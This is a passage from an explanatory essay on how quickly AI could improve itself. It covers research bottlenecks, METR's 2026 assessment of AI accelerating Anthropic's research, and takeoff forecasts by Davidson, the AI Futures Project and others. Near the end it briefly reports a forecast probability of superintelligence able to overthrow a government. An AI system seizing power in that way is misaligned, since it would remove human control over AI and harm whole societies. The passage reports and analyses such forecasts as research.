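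Companies can avoid some of this delay. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model all take effect without a new training run, although Ord expects these quick improvements to run out unless slower ones make new ones possible. Davidson's calculation also depends on companies being able to shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If they can, training time limits the speed of progress at first and makes it accelerate more slowly, but doesn't stop the acceleration. Otherwise, retraining could slow progress much more.

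### Choosing what to work on

Once AI labour is plentiful but chips are not, choosing which experiments to run matters more than thinking of them. Suppose a company can test 100 ideas a month, and one idea in 20 works. It gets five improvements a month whether its AI systems propose a thousand ideas or a million. If better judgement doubles the success rate, it gets ten. Perfect judgement would give it 100. Better choices could therefore speed up progress at most 20-fold on the same chips, unless the ideas also became more valuable.

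AI seems to be improving at these choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is evidence that AI can exercise research judgement, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covered individual decisions rather than a year of directing research.

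The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI will become reliable at many things that now rarely work, without becoming so intelligent that it transforms whole fields. For example, it could be far better than people at finding bugs while software development remained subject to much the same constraints. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI might make steady gains on benchmarks but be worse at finding major breakthroughs, such as ways for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar environments. They add that a system working to improve benchmark scores could still find such a breakthrough by accident.

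If people have to keep choosing which research to do, progress can't exceed the limit given by the partial-automation formula, however quickly AI does everything else. That limit disappears once AI can choose at least as well as they do. This could happen quite suddenly, because a company might keep people in charge until it trusted an AI to replace them.

### Many agents at once

AI companies can copy a researcher thousands of times, but the copies may get in one another's way. If each doubling of the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 40%, then multiplying their number by 1,000 raises it only about 32-fold. Some work also has to happen in order. For example, an experiment has to finish before anyone can analyse its results.

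Loosemore and Goertzel expected AI research to contain so many separate problems that AIs would rarely have to wait for one another. Eth and Davidson also expect AIs doing research to waste less effort than people do. An AI could make a plan and then copy itself, so every copy would already know the plan. The copies could also share a database in a way that people can't share memories. But copies of the same model may have the same blind spots and propose many of the same ideas.

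A company could avoid some duplicated work by using more efficient software to make each agent think faster instead of running more agents. This wouldn't shorten the wait for experiments, but it would shorten the reasoning between them. Duplicated work slows the loop, but progress still accelerates as long as r stays above one after accounting for the duplication.

### Tests in the physical world

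Software research takes place on computers, so AI could improve its own software for some time without a physical laboratory. Physical tests matter more for making better chips and for learning skills that an AI can't practise on a computer. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow to study how to make a chip. They suggest that a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from much smaller and faster experiments, though they accept that this may not be possible for some crucial tests.

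More AI labour can run many tests side by side, which helps when there are many things to try but doesn't make a single test faster. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner, even if an AI designs it in a minute.

These delays matter most if the takeoff counts as over only when AI surpasses experts in every field. An AI could become the world's best AI researcher while it was still waiting for evidence about medicine or engineering. Physical tests would then limit how fast it progressed in those fields and delay the end of the takeoff, but software progress could still accelerate rapidly.

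Data could cause a similar delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering the text that models learn from seems to bring a one-time gain. But AI could help design the practice tasks that models learn from later in training, so the supply of these tasks may be easier to expand.

### Chips and the limits of software

Loosemore and Goertzel thought the need for a supercomputer could slow the start of an intelligence explosion, because a company could build perhaps hundreds of them within a couple of years, but not a million. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect this number to reach many millions as systems grow. The first AI able to do all the research might still have to think for thousands of seconds to match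 one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The acceleration would start slowly and speed up as the software became more efficient.

The supply of chips could also limit the loop's speed later on. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, total research effort could grow no faster than that, and they assume it already grew about threefold a year in the past. Fully automated research would then improve software about as fast as people did.

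In a more extreme case, a shortage of chips would end the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to use them. Once the algorithms need more compute than the company has, further software research achieves nothing until more chips arrive. Researchers who no longer expected more chips might avoid this by looking for methods that work well on the chips they have.

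New chips also need data centres to run in. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. AI can't remove this obstacle just by writing better software, though a company might build elsewhere.

Even with enough chips for experiments, software can't improve forever on the same hardware. Signals take time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approached the best possible design, r would fall below one and the acceleration would end. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assume that this limit lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. At the recent rate of about one factor of ten a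 year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

The range is an assumption, but a comparison with the human brain suggests that there is a lot of room for more efficient training. Eth and Davidson estimate that a brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. The largest training runs in 2025 used close to 100 times as many, but none produced a system that could do everything a human researcher does.

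## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

Measuring how strong the feedback loop is now makes it easier to judge estimates of how strong it could become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed attempt and the source of METR's rough factor of two. Data from inside OpenAI and Google give a different impression, suggesting that AI is reliable only on very short research tasks.

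### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores, measurements from training runs, figures on compute and staffing, internal surveys and records of how much code its employees wrote. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. METR's team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time people, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

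The scores of those unreleased models were the most valuable part of the data, because a company can use a new model in its research long before the public sees it. Anyone who watches only public releases sees that progress late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. For an unreleased model, the relevant date was the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

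Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Some of the team disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that a program or a language model can grade. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it a little less likely that their expectations biased the estimate.

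### How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

The public part of the evidence is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of progress is the slope of a line fitted to models' scores over time, and the acceleration is the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. METR puts this ratio at 1.9.

On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph in several ways. It puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026), a critique, gives a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on Epoch's index has roughly gone with a doubling in the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. If the same rule held for Anthropic's index, the doubling time would have fallen from about four months to about two.

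The ratio's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

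Estimates also depend on what shape of line is fitted to the data. Anthropic's Mythos models, which sit above its earlier Opus line, scored much better than earlier models. thezvi says the data from public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The newer internal models make that harder to believe, because they kept improving at the faster rate. But the data also fit a jump followed by a more modest acceleration, which dprkay finds more natural. In one version, the new slope doesn't start until ten weeks after an early Mythos model, to allow time for the model to affect research.

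| Analysis | New rate relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Steeper slope ten weeks after an early Mythos model (dprkay) | 1.69 |

All of these figures are above one, so Anthropic's scores have probably accelerated, but how much is much less certain. A figure of 1.1 would mean that a year now brings about 13 months of progress at the old rate, and 2.9 would mean almost three years.

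METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The company's models may also have become better at benchmarks than at other work. The estimate could be too low because some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model's practical effects grew.

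### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but METR is confident that it didn't grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective estimate without decisive evidence, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the share of research that AI does. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, the other causes alone would have brought it to 1.2 times the old pace, so AI sped it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 gives a factor of about 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 gives about 2.1. These figures slightly understate AI's total contribution, since AI was already helping a little before October 2025.

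Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. But a company that had always hired quickly would already have had this benefit before October 2025, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if Anthropic began to add researchers faster or to add better ones.

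A more serious objection concerns reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when these models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI. Public scores show that Anthropic's own rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, but the industry's best models did not speed up a second time. Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the same one OpenAI had a year earlier.

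METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But this makes the straight line after October 2025 puzzling. If AI's contribution grew from a small share to 80% while the total pace stayed the same, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk at exactly the rate needed to offset that growth. It seems more plausible that the pace rose in stages. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has reached twice the old pace only recently. The graph has too few models, and their scores are too noisy, to show which account is right.

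The next few models should help show why Anthropic's scores began rising faster. If the company was catching up on a training method, its scores should keep rising at the present rate or more slowly. If AI is the main cause, and each model helps with research more than the last, the rise should speed up again.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had internal figures on how companies divide their chips between experiments and training, whereas most public estimates of the compute bottleneck rely on guesses. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident that it has found them all. It still concluded that there was a significant risk of progress accelerating further.

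### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material, but not what the material was. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. At one point, the public version replaces a researcher's favoured interpretation with the words "redacted non-AI factor". We therefore know that someone inside the company prefers an explanation other than AI, but we can't judge that explanation.

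Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing them. Naam still calls the redactions irresponsible because Anthropic expects AI to double its pace so soon. He thinks AI companies should compete to publish this kind of data, as OpenAI has begun to do.

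METR is not paid by the companies it studies. It relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies do give it free access to their models. Outsiders can see in public scores that Anthropic sped up in late 2025, but they still have to take METR's word for the 80% and for the absence of bottlenecks, which matter more for predicting a takeoff.

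### Why people feel much faster than the company is

In October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated them as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised the wording and sample size of an earlier staff survey.

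Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast overall. Suppose AI makes some steps in developing a model 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. By the formula for partial automation, overall progress is twice as fast if the faster steps used to take about 55% of the time. The remaining 45% still takes as long as before, whether people spend it waiting for a training run, deciding what to try next or getting access to chips.

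People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose AI sets up ten such experiments in a day. Without AI, the setup would have taken perhaps 15 days, and nobody would have done it because the experiments weren't worth that much time. Counting all 15 days as a gain therefore overstates how much more productive the researcher has become.

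Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of fourfold gains. Under this test, AI multiplies Anthropic's labour by four if the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance and instead have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing, without getting tired. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. Most people who answer a quick poll probably mean something much looser, such as how long today's programming would have taken by hand.

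The rise in these answers may still be informative. wunan cites an earlier median of 2 and mean of more than 3 among Anthropic's heaviest users, but suspects both were inflated. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the growth from 2 or 3 to 12 reflects a real improvement. But the polls used different questions and groups of people, so the trend is only slightly better evidence than the individual figures.

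Measures of output have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the rise still implies that coding tools alone have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

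In another of Anthropic's tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These are large improvements in useful skills, but a 52-fold gain on one test program doesn't make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. Its engineers have already optimised those runs, and much of the time goes into necessary calculations.

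### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated how much progress had sped up.

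The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. It matters only because companies attach rules to such numbers, and a threshold is not much use as a warning if the company can't tell whether it has passed it. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

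Anthropic's later figures have moved closer to METR's. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the assessment. An estimate from the index in a Haiku model's system card was about 1.7, or about 1.9 with the newest internal models included. After the assessment came out, McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

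Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI was speeding up its research, so its figures aren't necessarily too high. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors might welcome signs of fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also asking the whole industry to slow down, and fast progress supports his case. But admitting that AI had doubled the pace could bring stricter safety obligations.

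### How AI does on real research work

In September 2026, OpenAI published AI's monthly success rates on tasks of various lengths in the company's own research, covering January to July. In November, it added a longer series that used a new method. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but for only one period.

Naam compares these results with what benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times longer, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer. *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated the task length by a factor of more than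 100.

Part of this gap exists because METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the nine hours by ten gives about 53 minutes, which is still more than three times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. A benchmark needs problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is full of vague requests and half-finished code, and people may disagree about what counts as done.

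A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't matter much for a takeoff. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the rate Tadepalli took from METR's data, real work would be less than two years behind the benchmarks. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could do reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, forecasts based on steady doublings will give dates that are much too early.

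However, four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. As AI gets better, researchers are likely to trust it with harder requests. A 30-minute task in October could be harder than a 30-minute task in June, so the success rate might stay flat even though the AI had improved. Google's data covers only a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark lengths exaggerate what AI can do alone, but weaker evidence about how fast this ability is growing.

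Keeping up the pace of AI progress takes more and more resources, and Naam suggested in a September essay that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. If so, AI could do a great deal of useful research without any acceleration appearing in the scores.

### How both findings could be true

METR measured how quickly a company's models improve, whereas Naam looked at how long a task AI can finish reliably on its own. An assistant that can be trusted only with short tasks may still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of 30 tasks of 16 minutes each, and AI gets 80% of them right. The researcher spends three minutes checking each result, or 90 minutes in total, and another 96 minutes doing the six failed tasks by hand. The day's work then takes just over three hours, so the researcher is about 2.6 times as fast. The checking time is invented, but the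 example shows that AI doesn't need to work alone for hours to double someone's output.

Anthropic's employees similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It had not yet carried out any major, high-impact part of model training by itself, though there were signs that independent work would soon play a larger role. OpenAI's researchers also seem to find short tasks worth paying for. dprkay estimates from one of the company's charts that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was spending about $7,500 a day on it in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

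Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is getting twice as fast at raising AECI scores but hardly any faster at everything else, since the AECI tracks the kind of well-specified problem that AI is good at. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR acknowledged the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. METR studied only Anthropic, while Naam used almost no data from it, so their results may also differ because AI helps more at one company than at another.

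The length of a takeoff depends most on whether AI helps people or replaces them. If AI only helps, a twofold speedup could grow to threefold or fourfold and then level off. A hard takeoff needs AI that can run long, poorly defined projects without supervision, and judging by Naam's figures, AI still seems weak at this. METR's result makes a long plateau at the human pace less likely, but it isn't enough on its own to estimate how close full automation is.

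A monthly record of real tasks at Anthropic, like the one OpenAI publishes, would do the most to settle this question. Benchmarks may become less useful for answering it just as it becomes more urgent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and concluded on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

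## How long do current forecasts say the step will take?

Most forecasters who publish numbers turn this kind of evidence into a length of time in much the same way. They list milestones on the way to superintelligence and estimate the *human-only time* from each milestone to the next, which is how long people would take without help from AI. They then divide that time by the *speed-up factor*, which is how many times faster progress is with AI help. The factor rises with each milestone because the AI gets better.

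### Dividing by a rising number

Suppose that a step would take people ten years on their own. At a constant factor of 2, it takes five years. Now suppose that the factor starts at 2 and grows exponentially as the work advances, reaching 50 at the end. After a fraction p of the work, the factor is 2 × 25^p, so the whole step takes

∫₀¹ 10 ÷ (2 × 25^p) dp = 5 × (1 − 1/25) ÷ ln 25 ≈ 1.5 years

For any human-only time H and a factor that rises in this way from m₀ to m₁, the formula is

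calendar time = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

In the example, the first of the ten human-only years takes about five months and the last takes nine days. The first half of the work takes 15 of the 18 months, so the result depends much more on the starting factor than on the final one. A starting factor of 4 instead of 2 would cut the step to about 11 months. The final factor would have to be 500 instead of 50 to save as much time.

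The estimate also depends on how the factor rises. If it grew exponentially with calendar time instead of with the amount of work done, the same step would take only eight months, because less time would pass while the factor was low.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses this method to time the last part of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast starts from a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder and finishes tasks 30 times faster. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 of these agents for each of its researchers. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also has to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human.

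The next milestone is a *superintelligent AI researcher*. Its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice the superhuman researcher's lead over an automated version of the company's median researcher. The forecast period ends with artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over people at every cognitive task.

| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up factor | Simulated length |
|---|---|---|---|
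| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

These are central estimates for a company whose training compute doesn't grow. The three lengths add up to ten months, but the central estimate for all three steps together is about a year, because each step could be very slow, and the chance that at least one will be is higher than the chance for any single step. The human-only times add up to 118 years. If the factor stayed at 5, the three steps would take almost 24 years, so the one-year forecast depends almost entirely on the factor rising.

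Kokotajlo and Lifland got the initial 5 by guessing how research would benefit if coding took very little time and effort. For example, a company could give all its compute to one urgent project at a time, since new code would always be ready when an experiment finished. They guessed that this alone would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Combining it with smaller experiments, less waste and a few other effects gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

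Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods to estimate the factor of 25. The first multiplied separate guesses about each way the AI would help and gave 417, which they thought was too high. The second started from a poll of six AI safety researchers, who said they would work at about 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers working 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they worked, so progress would speed up about sevenfold (30 × 22%). After adjustments for the number, quality and similarity of the AI researchers, this method gave 26. The third adjusted the answers of five current or former employees of AI companies to a similar question and gave 24.

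The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods multiply by 2.5 to account for every AI being as good as the best human researcher, a number taken from one survey of eight people. The second method's range was 8 to 139. With a factor of 8 instead of 25, and the later factors reduced in proportion, the formula gives about two years from start to finish.

The human-only times are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 19 years by assuming that people would need ten years of research to reach an automated median researcher and five more to reach a superhuman one, so the total research effort would grow 1.5-fold, from ten years to 15. They assumed the next gap was twice as large, so the total would have to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19. If going from the median researcher to the superhuman one took ten years instead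 of five, the same method would give 60 years, and the step would take 11 months instead of four.

Their 80% range for superintelligence ran from three months after the superhuman coder to some time after 2100. They also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected the first two steps to take about seven months and a year, more than twice as long.

The assumptions also imply returns to research (r) of about 4, well above the 1.2 that Tom Davidson was then using. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the historical data understate r. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old system. It might be more relevant to measure how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new system, and sometimes no amount would be enough. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, wouldn't catch up with the best chess programs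 even if he studied for billions of years. This is a good reason to think r is higher than the usual estimates, but the extra compute an old algorithm would need is much harder to measure, so the figure of 4 is still mostly judgement.

### Davidson's distance and speed

Two years earlier, Davidson had used a different method in a report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. That report is the source of his three-year estimate for going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. AI at the starting point could therefore add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, which would be much more visible than a superhuman coder inside one company.

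Davidson estimated the time between these points by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance was the increase in effective compute needed, and he guessed that training AI to do all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much as training it to do a fifth of them. That is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. If human investment alone raised effective compute by half an order of magnitude each year, the increase would take eight years.

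He then added complications one at a time. A more careful model of human investment raised the estimate from eight years to about 12, and letting AI help with research and the economy lowered it to five. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median fell to about three years. Part of this last drop came from a constraint on the inputs, which was that if AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train, the distance to it can't be very large.

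The middle 80% of the simulated results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For tasks in hardware and software research alone, the median was longer, at 4.3 years. The longer period is consistent with Davidson's expectation that AI would automate research more easily than other work, because AI would then reach 20% of research tasks earlier, and the period would start sooner.

Davidson spent less time on the step from there to significantly superhuman AI. He guessed it would take less than a year, on the simpler grounds that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AI would increase the effort going into it more than tenfold.

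The 2023 model is now mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates the difference between a date and a duration. Davidson expected the takeoff to last about three years but probably not to begin for more than a decade, since the model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043.

His later work for Forethought started from the full automation of AI research. Shortly before it was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland described his estimate as a 50% chance that AI would then compress three years of ordinary progress into one. This estimate measures how much progress would happen in a fixed time, not how long it would take to reach a milestone. Three years of ordinary progress would include growth in compute, so we can't compare them directly with the human-only years in the AI 2027 forecast, which assume that compute stays the same. Three years of progress might also not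 be enough to reach superintelligence.

### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also start from full automation. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if the returns to research stayed at their estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. The paper's more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

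The calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. On this average, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software now takes to double the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

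4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The averaged figures rest on the generous assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster at any given level of software. Most people would expect some of the extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. If doubling them only doubled the pace, the step would take 23 months instead of 17, with the same r of about 1.4. If it raised the pace by 40%, the step would take nearly four years.

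The calculation could also overestimate the time, because it assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes as long as a doubling does now. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company, which employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers on its present chips. If the extra labour made the first doubling take one-fifth as long, the 17 months would shrink to less than four.

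The relative size of these errors depends mostly on whether experiments run short of compute, and the paper calls the evidence on that mixed. In two of the three areas, its ranges for r also extend below 1. Davidson and Daniel Eth co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work. But it shows that senior people at competing companies now take a very short interval seriously enough to put their names to it.

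### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

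They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does with little supervision point to late 2027.
- The growing benefit from each extra point on the capabilities index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year ago.
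- Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, extended exponentially, give mid-2028.
- The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The date is later if the runs also have to match a factor of 1.2 in May.

Most of these five results extend a recent acceleration at one company, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model behind the last result gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that match therefore means relying on a small and unusual part of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why it was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

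Most of these methods only date the start of the final stretch, but the two sets of probabilities imply a rough length for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that AI beats the top experts by the end of that year. In five of every seven cases where the first happens, the second would then follow by the end of the year. If the superhuman researcher is equally likely to arrive at any time in 2027 and the gap between the two is always the same length, that gap must be two sevenths of a year, or about three and a half months. Changing the 70% to 80%, and the 50% to either end of the published range, gives gaps of about two to seven months.

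The forecast dates have moved a great deal. The *AI 2027* scenario placed the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027. The project's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the new date for superintelligence was 2034. thezvi reports that Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in November 2026.

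Forecasters can revise the date of a takeoff without revising its length. The 2026 revision that bears most directly on length came in August, when Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Paul Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, also gave much shorter timelines in November. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in capability within the next year or two as AI automates AI research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel put Christiano's probability of superintelligence that could overthrow a government at one in three if nobody slows down.

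This is also a date, and it is compatible with Christiano's earlier view that people would use mediocre AI researchers before great ones arrived. But if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast under his economic test, because output would not have doubled over any earlier four-year period.

Some people who take these forecasts seriously have shifted their estimates less. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were still nothing close to one at the end of 2028.

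### People who expect something slower

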